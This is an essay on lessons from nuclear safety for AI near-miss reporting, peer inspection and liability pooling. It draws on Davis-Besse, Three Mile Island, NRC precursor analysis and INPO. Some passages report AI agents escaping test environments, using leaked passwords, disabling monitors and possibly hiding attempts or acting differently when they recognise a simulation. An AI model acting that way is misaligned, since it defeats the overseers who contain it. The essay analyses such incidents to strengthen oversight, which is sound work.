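On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), and the reactor began losing its cooling water.

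The instruments made this hard to recognize. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil and pushed up the level in the pressurizer, the tank that operators watched to judge how much water the reactor had. So the tank looked full even though the reactor was running short of water. The operators had learned never to overfill the tank, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. Fortunately, the reactor was at low power. After about 20 minutes they realized the relief valve was open and closed a second valve behind it.

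Three Mile Island's reactor came from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse's, Babcock & Wilcox. On March 28, 1979, its relief valve also stuck open, the pressurizer again looked full, and the operators again cut back the emergency water. But this reactor had been running at nearly full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted. Derivan (2014), who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*.

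Several people had seen the danger in time. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the company never passed the warning on. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and did not tell its other customers. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, and the company had not told customers about that either.

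A warning might still have got lost at Three Mile Island. Analysts with no nuclear background sorted the reports from other plants, and a summary could take months to reach the person in charge of training. Operators had one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere. The plant's own relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident, and the company responded by installing an indicator light. But the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

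### Calculating how close an event came

After the accident, American plant owners founded an organization to share lessons among plants, and the NRC began to analyze operating experience systematically. The NRC's main tool for near misses is the Accident Sequence Precursor program, set up in the summer of 1979. The program's first major report, published in June 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

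A precursor is an event that did not damage the reactor core but would have done so if certain other things had also failed. Analysts identify those other failures and work out how likely they were. They start with the written event reports that operators must file. Idaho National Laboratory checks 100 to 200 of these a year against a list of criteria and drops about 85 percent. For the rest, a quick calculation may be enough. In a detailed analysis, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what happened, then considers whether the crew could have repaired or replaced the failed equipment in time. A second analyst checks the work. If the event is a precursor, the operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

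For an event such as a sudden shutdown or a power cut, the result is a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event would have ended in core damage:

CCDP ≈ the sum, over every sequence that ends in core damage, of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one further failure in the sequence, given the failures before it. Equipment that failed in the real event gets a probability of 1. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability of failing, because it could have failed.

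In an invented example, a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. Two sequences of events could still lead to core damage.

- The second generator fails (0.05), a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity fails (0.02), and the crew does not restore power in time (0.1). The product is 0.0001.
- The second generator works, but the electric pump fails (0.01), the steam-driven pump fails (0.02), and the crew cannot find another way to supply water (0.05). The product is 0.00001.

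The total is 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000. If the second generator has the same bad part that stopped the first, its chance of failing might be 0.5 instead of 0.05. The total then rises to 0.00101, or about 1 in 1,000. Much of an analyst's skill is spotting such connections.

Sometimes equipment is broken for a while and nothing calls on it. The analyst then calculates how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted:

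ΔCDP ≈ (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

If a broken pump raises the accident rate from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000 a year and stays broken for three months, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of an accident.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classifies an event as a precursor if its result is at least 1 in a million, an "important" precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The agency includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. Some plants have a higher minimum threshold for shutdowns and power cuts, so that routine shutdowns do not fill the list. In 1999 the agency's safety goals allowed no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

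### What the calculations revealed

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's July 2024 list also happened at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers there found the deep corrosion in the reactor's lid that was later rated level 3 on the nuclear event scale. The agency estimated that the corrosion raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

That estimate covers other faults besides the one in the lid. If the lid had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and the plant would have had to collect it in a sump and pump it back in. Staff also discovered that debris might have clogged the sump and that the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating the water. Assessing each problem separately would have missed much of the danger, because the fault most likely to cause a leak existed alongside faults in the equipment needed to survive one.

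*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports for 2024, of which 24 needed further analysis and nine were precursors. Inspectors' findings added a tenth precursor that had no event report. The decade to 2024 had 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total estimated risk, which shows why it helps to weigh events by risk as well as count them.

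Comparing plants also reveals patterns that a single operator would struggle to see. Sixteen precursors in three years involved failed emergency generators, which equals the highest number in the program's history. Hunter found no statistically significant increase over the whole decade, but with so few events the test could easily miss a real increase.

Operators can leave failed equipment out of their reports if it had a working backup. This exception keeps the number of reports manageable, but it hides some near misses because the program's analysts may never learn that two faults overlapped. The analysts search up to a year of the plant's other reports for overlaps and consult inspectors, which only partly solves the problem.

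An event's probability score is also a poor guide to how much it can teach. The September 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored 1 in 1,000, just enough to count as significant. In December 1977, operators at the same plant tested two emergency water pumps and found that neither worked properly, which scored 3 in 100. A regulator with both scores in 1978 would probably have worried about the pumps first. The September event mattered because trained operators misread their instruments, and people's misunderstandings are harder to model than broken pumps.

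### Why the international system is closed

Countries share reports of near misses through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run together. National coordinators meet every year, according to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting for National Coordinators of the International Reporting System*. Bilic Zabric and Zahradka's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*, a page last updated in 2012, puts the number of participating countries at 33. They write that the system is for organizations professionally involved in nuclear power, such as regulators, plant operators, equipment makers and research institutes.

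The OECD rules for the system require its staff to forward each report to participants within three working days and mark it "Restricted" unless someone specifies otherwise. The restriction is meant to encourage candor, because a useful report may name the maker of a defective part or admit a mistake before the investigation is finished. Governments would probably send fewer and vaguer reports if journalists and foreign critics could read them.

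The public gets periodic summaries instead. PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience* describes one that covers 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 and groups the lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. That is 82 reports a year, about one for every five reactors in the world, so countries evidently share only selected events. Outsiders cannot check which events countries left out or whether anyone acted on the lessons.

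This secrecy harms the public less in the United States than it might seem. The NRC publishes most operators' event reports and its own precursor analyses, so Americans can usually read about a domestic event without access to the international system. AI has no comparable public record, so a closed system for AI developers would keep far more from the public.

### What counts as a near miss in AI

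The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. It advises companies to set criteria and severity scores for both near misses and incidents, and to build ways to stop an agent quickly when either occurs.

Definitions of "near miss" differ in which outcome was narrowly avoided. An agent's harmless escape from a test environment can count as a control incident under the federal definition, but Wei and Heim would call it a near miss. A near miss under the federal definition happens before the agent escapes, such as when it tries a blocked connection and gives up, or when an engineer discovers that the connection had been open all week but the agent had not used it.

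A September 2026 GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara recommends that reporting laws cover near misses. Lawmakers who follow it will have to choose between these meanings of the term. Under Wei and Heim's meaning, companies would report breakouts that hurt nobody. Under the federal meaning, they would also report failed attempts, though a monthly count of those would usually be enough.

Near-miss reporting is one of seven recommendations in the brief. Most have a nuclear counterpart.

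| GovAI's recommendation | Closest practice in American nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Operators report degraded safeguards even if nobody is harmed |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Operators also report events during testing and while a reactor is shut down |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | The NRC sends its own inspectors after serious events |
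| Require more reliable ways to tell which agent acted | None needed, since a plant's equipment stays at the plant |
| Specify the data that developers must preserve | Plants keep operating records, and regulations specify what a written report must contain |
| Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | The NRC is more lenient about many violations that operators find and correct themselves |
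| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Reports include planned repairs, inspectors follow up, and the NRC publishes precursor analyses |

Kara argues that voluntary investigations of the 2026 breakouts identified concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. The EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. The second gap resembles the one before Three Mile Island, when an engineer had identified the problem but no one made sure operators heard about it.

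Preserving data is probably the most urgent recommendation, because nobody can recover deleted records. Suppose a company keeps its agents' activity logs for 30 days. In March an agent tries to copy a password and fails. In May an engineer discovers that the monitoring system was switched off for part of March. The March logs have been deleted by then, so nobody can find out whether the agent tried again while monitoring was off. Precursor analysts can look for overlapping faults because the earlier records still exist.

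### Who benefits when reports stay confidential

The usual model for confidential reporting comes from aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls flying into the corner of restricted airspace. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he had permission to enter. He reported the error to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the outcome. It kept his identity confidential, and because he reported promptly, he had limited immunity for an unintentional violation. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

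Accascina compares this with the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation proposed in 2026. SAFE would let AI developers and users share failures without each report leading to a lawsuit or a public-relations crisis. But it would be an organization of participating companies and other bodies, with governments as "non-controlling observers", and has no equivalent of NASA. Accascina supports the project but asks whether the secrecy would protect the company whose system failed, the users still exposed to the fault, or the researchers trying to understand it. He worries that embarrassment to a company could gradually come to count as a safety reason for withholding information.

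| System | Who receives the full report | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear event reports | The NRC | Most reports, except security matters |
| International nuclear system | Nuclear organizations in participating countries | Periodic summaries |
| American aviation system | NASA | A database without names, and safety bulletins |
| SAFE, as proposed | Participating organizations | Possibly some findings and advice, subject to safety considerations |

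His rule is to keep reports confidential and make the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire and someone can review. The company could correct mistakes and point out specific dangers in publishing, but could not decide alone what to publish. This seems right for near misses. Other developers need to know that an agent used a leaked password to leave its test environment, and they can usually learn that without knowing whose agent it was.

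In the comments, a reader named Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would give AI companies immunity after the breakouts of summer 2026. He also objected that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, while the public learned of the breakouts only when the companies chose to disclose them. He described how an agent called ROME escaped while the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. A firewall caught the escape, and the team assumed it was an ordinary security breach until they matched the firewall's records to the agent's training records. The episode then appeared as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press did not notice it for months. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists.

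Flores is right that a voluntary system gives outsiders little leverage over a company that prefers silence. Confidential reporting should therefore supplement legal duties and outside monitoring rather than be abandoned. His objection to immunity is weaker for near misses than for incidents. Immunity may deprive someone harmed by an agent of compensation, but the public gives up much less by promising not to punish a company that promptly reports a near miss, because nobody was harmed. A trial safe harbor could therefore start with near misses and exclude concealment and deliberate violations.

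Aviation protects the individual pilot who reports a mistake, and the closest equivalent at an AI company is the engineer who left a connection open or noticed that a monitor had failed. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but most near misses would fall well short of that. A public body could accept confidential reports from employees and protect them from dismissal and lawsuits, while the company remained liable for any harm its product caused. The body would then hear about some events that managers preferred to keep quiet.

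Proposals for AI have mostly focused on companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers report near misses to governments, one another and independent experts, but share commercially sensitive details about how they build their models only with governments. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. In a voluntary version, developers would pay a kind of bond up front and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. In a compulsory version, the law would protect them from liability that arose from taking part.

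Excluding developers that do not contribute discourages free riding, but it also withholds safety lessons from the companies that may need them most. The relief valves at Three Mile Island would have been just as dangerous if the plant's owner had never shared a report. A better system would share urgent warnings with every developer and reserve detailed analyses for those that contribute.

The private agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum covers flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which found the details of how companies use it unclear. None of the three categories explicitly includes an agent that goes beyond its limits on its own. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response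 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) does include autonomous action and loss of control among the risks that call for timely notice.

### Collecting near misses without being able to weigh them

Nuclear analysts can estimate the danger of a near miss because engineers have mapped the sequences that lead to core damage and know roughly how often pumps, valves and generators fail. For AI, nobody has an agreed list of the steps between an agent leaving its test environment and a disaster, or knows how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail at each step.

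Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is also less reliable with AI agents. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 percent of escape attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But an agent that has beaten the first safeguard is probably more capable or more persistent than most. If it has a 50 percent chance of beating the second and then an 80 percent chance of beating the third, one attempt in 25 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8). Nuclear analysts deal with shared causes of failure too, but broken equipment doesn't look for ways to disable other safeguards, as an agent might. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls.

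Nuclear estimates were also rough at first. The expert group that called for precursor analysis in 1978 had been reviewing the first big study of reactor risk. It concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, but still thought the method was useful for studying real events. That is a fair argument for starting with rough models of AI accidents, as long as nobody treats the results as measurements. A regulator could use such a model to decide which events to investigate first, but should not use it to declare a system safe.

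Nobody can rerun a reactor accident, but an AI developer that has kept the model version, its instructions and a copy of the test environment can repeat a near miss many times in isolation. If an agent tried one blocked connection and stopped, for example, the developer might repeat the test 1,000 times and find that the agent looks for another way out in 60 runs and succeeds in 3. That would put the probability of finding a way out at roughly 0.3 percent for this model in this setting. The estimate would be better evidence than an engineer's guess, but it would not show what the agent might do afterwards on the real internet, and a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently in it.

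Developers can measure safeguards in a similar way. A company could secretly stage 200 examples of an agent breaking its limits and count how many its monitoring system catches. If the system misses 12, its measured miss rate is 6 percent, and the true rate for cases like those is probably between 3 and 10 percent. If the same system caught 47 real attempts that month, a reasonable estimate is that it missed about three more. That estimate could be too low, because real attempts may be harder to spot than staged ones, especially if the agent is trying to hide them.

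Some useful figures don't require estimating probabilities. Babcock & Wilcox could have learned a great deal just by counting how often the same kind of valve had stuck open. AI companies could count near misses by type, such as using a password without permission, disabling a monitor or contacting an outsider, and record how often each type recurs after a supposed fix. They should also report how many tasks their agents carried out, since 40 near misses in a million tasks is a rate a thousand times higher than 40 in a billion. Wei and Heim mention insurance as one use for incident data, and an insurer would need the total number of tasks to set a price.

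Near-miss counts would go up when a company improved its monitoring, even if its agents behaved no worse. Punishing every increase would encourage companies to stop looking for near misses. A regulator should compare the count with the results of the staged tests, and be most suspicious of a company that reports very few near misses and has never checked how many its monitors fail to catch.

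## Companies that inspect one another

A regulator may struggle to tell whether a company's monitoring is any good. Engineers who run the same kind of system elsewhere would usually find out faster. Since the early 1980s, American nuclear plant owners have had such engineers inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the owners founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island.

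### How INPO grades a plant

Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its 22 members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors each has, and these dues supply most of an operating budget of about $110 million. These figures come from the part INPO wrote about itself in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The members' chief executives sit on INPO's board. About 70 of its 375 staff are on loan, typically for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

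INPO visits each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews, traditionally by 18 to 25 specialists, alternate with smaller visits whose team depends on the plant's recent performance. A basic team has four people. The evaluators watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies and try to see the plant when it is busiest. They compare what they find with INPO's own standards, which often go beyond federal rules, so they can criticize habits that break no regulation, such as relying on one experienced colleague to catch everybody's mistakes.

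The team gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the result at a closing meeting. The team also shares its hunches about problems that have not yet hurt performance. For years, INPO's president displayed the grades, with names, at a private meeting of all the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit there while his peers saw its grade.

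Grades also affect what owners pay to insure their plants against damage. The plant owners collectively own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO's members have told INPO to give it copies of the evaluation reports.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. If a member ignores it, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then to the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it told the owner's board that top management was to blame, and the two most senior executives soon left.

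Between visits, INPO collects reports of events and sends out the lessons. The two highest levels of report it issues contain recommendations that every member must act on, and evaluators check at the next visit whether each plant has done so.

Outsiders see almost none of this. Members must keep evaluation reports internal and try to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. If INPO learns of a violation of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC hears about it. But the public cannot check whether INPO's grades are strict.

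After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on similar lines. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centers, whose members include companies in Canada, China, Romania and South Africa. American export controls have recently limited what INPO can share with WANO.

### Why owners accepted it

Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island threatened the existence of the whole nuclear industry. By his account, an owner could run its own plant perfectly and still lose it if another owner's plant melted down, because voters and politicians would not distinguish between the two. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 after the accident at Fukushima, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them. Each owner therefore had a selfish reason to want the worst plant in the country to improve.

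Several other conditions made cooperation easier. Most utilities were regional monopolies in 1979, so an owner lost no customers by helping a neighbor. American plants used two basic types of reactor, so a lesson about a valve at one plant often applied at twenty others. The NRC could also close a plant whose owner ignored INPO, as it did at Peach Bottom.

The owners also share liability for accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of the damaged plant is legally responsible even without proof of fault, but the whole industry pays.

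| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private liability insurance | The damaged plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Shared pool | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

If claims exceed the total coverage, Congress decides whether to provide more. An owner of 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. So far no owner has had to pay into the pool. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, which the first layer of insurance covered.

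A Substack post by aashishreddy argues that INPO emerged partly because operators realized that a rival's negligence could cost them money through the shared liability pool. This is doubtful as a main cause, because in 1979, when INPO was founded, an owner could owe the pool at most $5 million per reactor, far less than it stood to lose if the public turned against nuclear power. Shared liability probably did more to keep INPO going than to start it.

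### What improved, and who deserves the credit

American plants have improved greatly. In 1980 they produced about 56 percent of what they could have produced at full power all year, and in 2000 about 88 percent. INPO now reports that the median plant can run at more than 93 percent of its capacity, by a slightly different measure that excludes losses beyond the plant's control. Unplanned shutdowns are much rarer, radiation doses to workers are near record lows, and the NRC's count of accident precursors has fallen.

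A reactor's output alone is a poor measure of safety, because owners who cared only about money would also want more of it. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors ran about 10 percent better after states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few companies bought many of the plants. So commercial pressure explains part of the gain in output.

INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because so much else changed after 1979. The NRC wrote new rules and enforced them more strictly, operators gained experience, and owners replaced unreliable equipment. Every plant owner joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Jeff Place of INPO, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities' staff most of the credit and describes INPO as one contributor among several. The Nation's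 *After Three Mile Island* credits any safety culture the industry had to protesters against new plants, who learned enough engineering and law to find specific faults.

INPO's best evidence that it helps comes from its responses to particular problems. In 2016, for example, it noticed that operators were making basic errors more often. It sent teams to more than 20 of the affected sites and issued recommendations, and it says performance improved and stayed better. But INPO steps in when figures are unusually bad, and such figures tend to improve somewhat without intervention. INPO and the NRC also both failed to catch the corrosion in Davis-Besse's reactor lid in time.

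Rees based his account on well over one hundred interviews. They are good evidence of how INPO pressured executives, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents that pressure prevented.

### What AI companies have built

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to INPO. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves out SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer. The members' information-sharing agreement dates from March 2025.

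According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Developers may also brief governments voluntarily, though the Forum wants clearer legal protection for sharing.

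This resembles INPO's exchange of lessons between plants, but without the inspections. The Forum doesn't grade its members or send teams into their offices, so no evaluator asks why two years later if a company does nothing about a warning.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious body, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier safety promises, and set qualifications for auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. They did not expect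 the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors.

Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. But federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency approves its rules. A voluntary authority with no government agency behind it would lack both supports. INPO also began as a voluntary body, but its members already had a regulator that could shut them down.

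### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they supply, and courts are skeptical of the defense that such limits protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe construction.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety reasons. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers sued all four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They say they object to a private agreement,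 not to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They will have to show that the four public statements amounted to such an agreement.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already tried to put one into the annual defense bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. The administration also seems to see the request as an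 attempt to keep competitors out, judging by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was to refuse an exemption but welcome official guidance. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to state in advance, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another thought that antitrust officials had neither the expertise nor the authority to weigh safety against competition. At least one thought that any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, and warned of a slippery slope without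 either.

They were answering the hardest version of the question. But a company that warns a rival about a jailbreak, or lets the rival's engineers check its test environment, does not reduce what either company sells. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

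AI companies that inspect one another could adopt limits like INPO's. Its members do not share power market data through it, and it expects them not to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. An AI equivalent would run into trouble if a bad grade from competitors could delay a product's release. It would be safer for evaluators to report what they found and let the company or a regulator decide whether to delay.

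### How well the conditions fit AI

The most obvious difference is that AI companies compete for customers. A ChatGPT subscriber can switch to Claude in minutes, whereas a household in 1979 could not change its electricity supplier if the local reactor had a bad year. Still, INPO survived the arrival of competition in parts of the American electricity market, so competition does not rule out peer inspection. Secrecy is the worse problem. An engineer visiting another company's nuclear plant learns little that would help her employer take its customers, but at an AI company she might learn how to train a better model. Evaluators could avoid training methods and examine how the company contains its agents, protects its model weights and responds to alarms. Barring evaluators from returning to a competitor for a year would also help, though the institute would then find it much harder to fill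 jobs with staff on loan.

AI systems are similar enough for developers to learn from one another. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and developers face the same basic task of keeping agents inside a test environment. Grading AI developers would be harder than grading nuclear plants, because evaluators at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can draw on decades of settled practice. A visit every two years would also miss several generations of models. INPO has monitored plants continuously since 2014, and an AI body would have to monitor developers continuously from the start.

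The United States has no AI regulator that can close a laboratory as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a nuclear plant. A company that received a bad grade could leave the inspection scheme, and the other members could do little beyond embarrassing it. Such a regulator is the condition that AI most clearly lacks, and governments could create one without waiting for the industry to agree.

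Pooled liability would also need a law. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest following Price-Anderson by having a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices and rewarding those that meet strict standards with limits on liability. They acknowledge that limiting what a company pays does not limit the harm. They would also hold developers responsible for some misuse by others, as nuclear operators are when poor security lets someone cause damage.

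aashishreddy lists what insurers would need first: standard safety tests that let them tell a careful company from a careless one, records that connect a model to the harm, and a government promise to cover losses too large for any pool. The post would also have insurers assess the company as a whole, much as nuclear regulation targets the licensed operator and not individual parts of the reactor.

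The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. To match the nuclear pool, five companies would each have to pledge more than $3 billion, which Google could afford more easily than a company that is still losing money. The companies would also need to agree on how to divide the cost, since AI has no natural unit for dividing it, like the reactor. A smaller pool that paid to investigate and repair damage from break-ins by AI agents would be easier to set up, and would give its members some reason to look at one another's safeguards.

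It is harder to tell whether AI companies share one another's fate. Events in 2026 give some support to the idea. An Anthropic model's visa applications led the White House to make demands of AI companies generally, and OpenAI's failed test led other developers to look for similar problems of their own. If an AI system killed a large number of people, politicians would be unlikely to restrict only the company that made it.

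But governments have also singled out individual companies. The United States reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 alone, and the EU opened its investigation into OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face breach without accusing any other company. Customers who lose trust in one chatbot can switch to another, so a company may gain business when a rival is embarrassed. Nuclear plant owners had no comparable chance to profit from the accident at Three Mile Island.

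A disaster at one AI company would probably hurt the others too, but when it comes to smaller failures, the companies are probably ordinary competitors. Peer inspection would therefore have the best chance of working if it began with the failures that could bring restrictions on all of them, such as an agent escaping its controls or someone stealing the weights of a dangerous model. But members could inspect only one another, and a disaster could just as easily come from a developer that never joined or from someone running an open-weight model at home.

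## Inspectors on site and independent investigators

Companies can opt out of private inspection schemes, but not out of inspections required by law. American nuclear and meat inspectors work inside the plants they oversee, and lawmakers in Congress and California now want to put outsiders inside AI companies too. Accident investigators work out what happened after a failure, and so far AI companies have decided whether to let them in.

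### The resident inspector

The NRC began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the practice after Three Mile Island. A site normally has a senior resident inspector and at least one colleague. They work for the NRC, but the operator must give them an office at the plant. Federal regulations let them move around as freely as plant employees and forbid those employees to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

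Much of the work is routine. A resident inspector reads the control room's log, looks through the problems that workers reported overnight, and picks a few things to check in person. If the log lists a backup pump as ready, she may check whether its valves are in the right position. She watches tests and repairs, and asks why a job has been waiting for months. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine areas such as fire protection. When something goes wrong, the agency can send the resident to look while the operator is still describing the event over the phone.

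Inspectors who spend years among the same people can start to think like them. The NRC limits how long a resident can stay at one plant and bars its inspectors from owning stock in the companies they regulate. Its managers visit to check residents' work, and residents spend time at other plants for comparison. But when inspectors rotate out, they take several years' knowledge of a plant's weak spots with them. Rotation also makes the job harder to fill, since many plants are remote and residents' families have to keep moving.

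Resident inspectors do not see everything at a plant. The corroded lid at Davis-Besse was inside a building that people seldom enter while the reactor is running. The company had photographed rust-colored deposits on the lid two years before workers found the hole, and it gave the NRC inaccurate information about the lid's condition. The inspectors could have asked for the photographs, but nobody at the agency understood the significance of the deposits.

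### How a finding gets its color

Since 2000 the NRC has used its Reactor Oversight Process to grade inspectors' findings. An inspector must first show a "performance deficiency", meaning that the operator failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. A pump that breaks without warning counts as a deficiency if workers skipped its maintenance, but not if the operator maintained it properly.

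The inspector then drops minor deficiencies and grades the rest by how much they reduced safety. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasing significance. For reactor equipment, analysts estimate how much the deficiency raised the chance of core damage. They use a similar method for accident precursors, but there they count everything that was wrong at the plant at the time rather than grading one deficiency at a time. For emergency planning and some other subjects, where no one can calculate such a probability, inspectors follow decision charts.

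If the preliminary color is worse than green, the operator can argue its case before the NRC decides. The final colors and the figures operators report, such as unplanned shutdowns, determine how much attention the plant gets. A plant with only green results receives the standard inspections. Worse results bring extra inspections, then meetings with more senior officials, and eventually an order to stay shut. The NRC rated the Davis-Besse lid red.

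The NRC handles lies to inspectors, false records and other deliberate violations separately from its color grades, with fines and sometimes criminal referrals, because a company that misleads its regulator can make those grades meaningless.

The process could soon become less demanding. In 2025 the US president ordered the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors and reduce unnecessary burdens, as part of a wider rewrite of its rules.

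### Meat plants and other food factories

An American slaughterhouse cannot legally operate without a federal inspector, or a state one under an equivalent program. Inspectors from the Agriculture Department examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. In plants that only process meat, such as sausage factories, they visit at least once every shift. They can immediately stop the use of a dirty machine, and they can withhold the government's mark of inspection, without which the company can't sell the meat.

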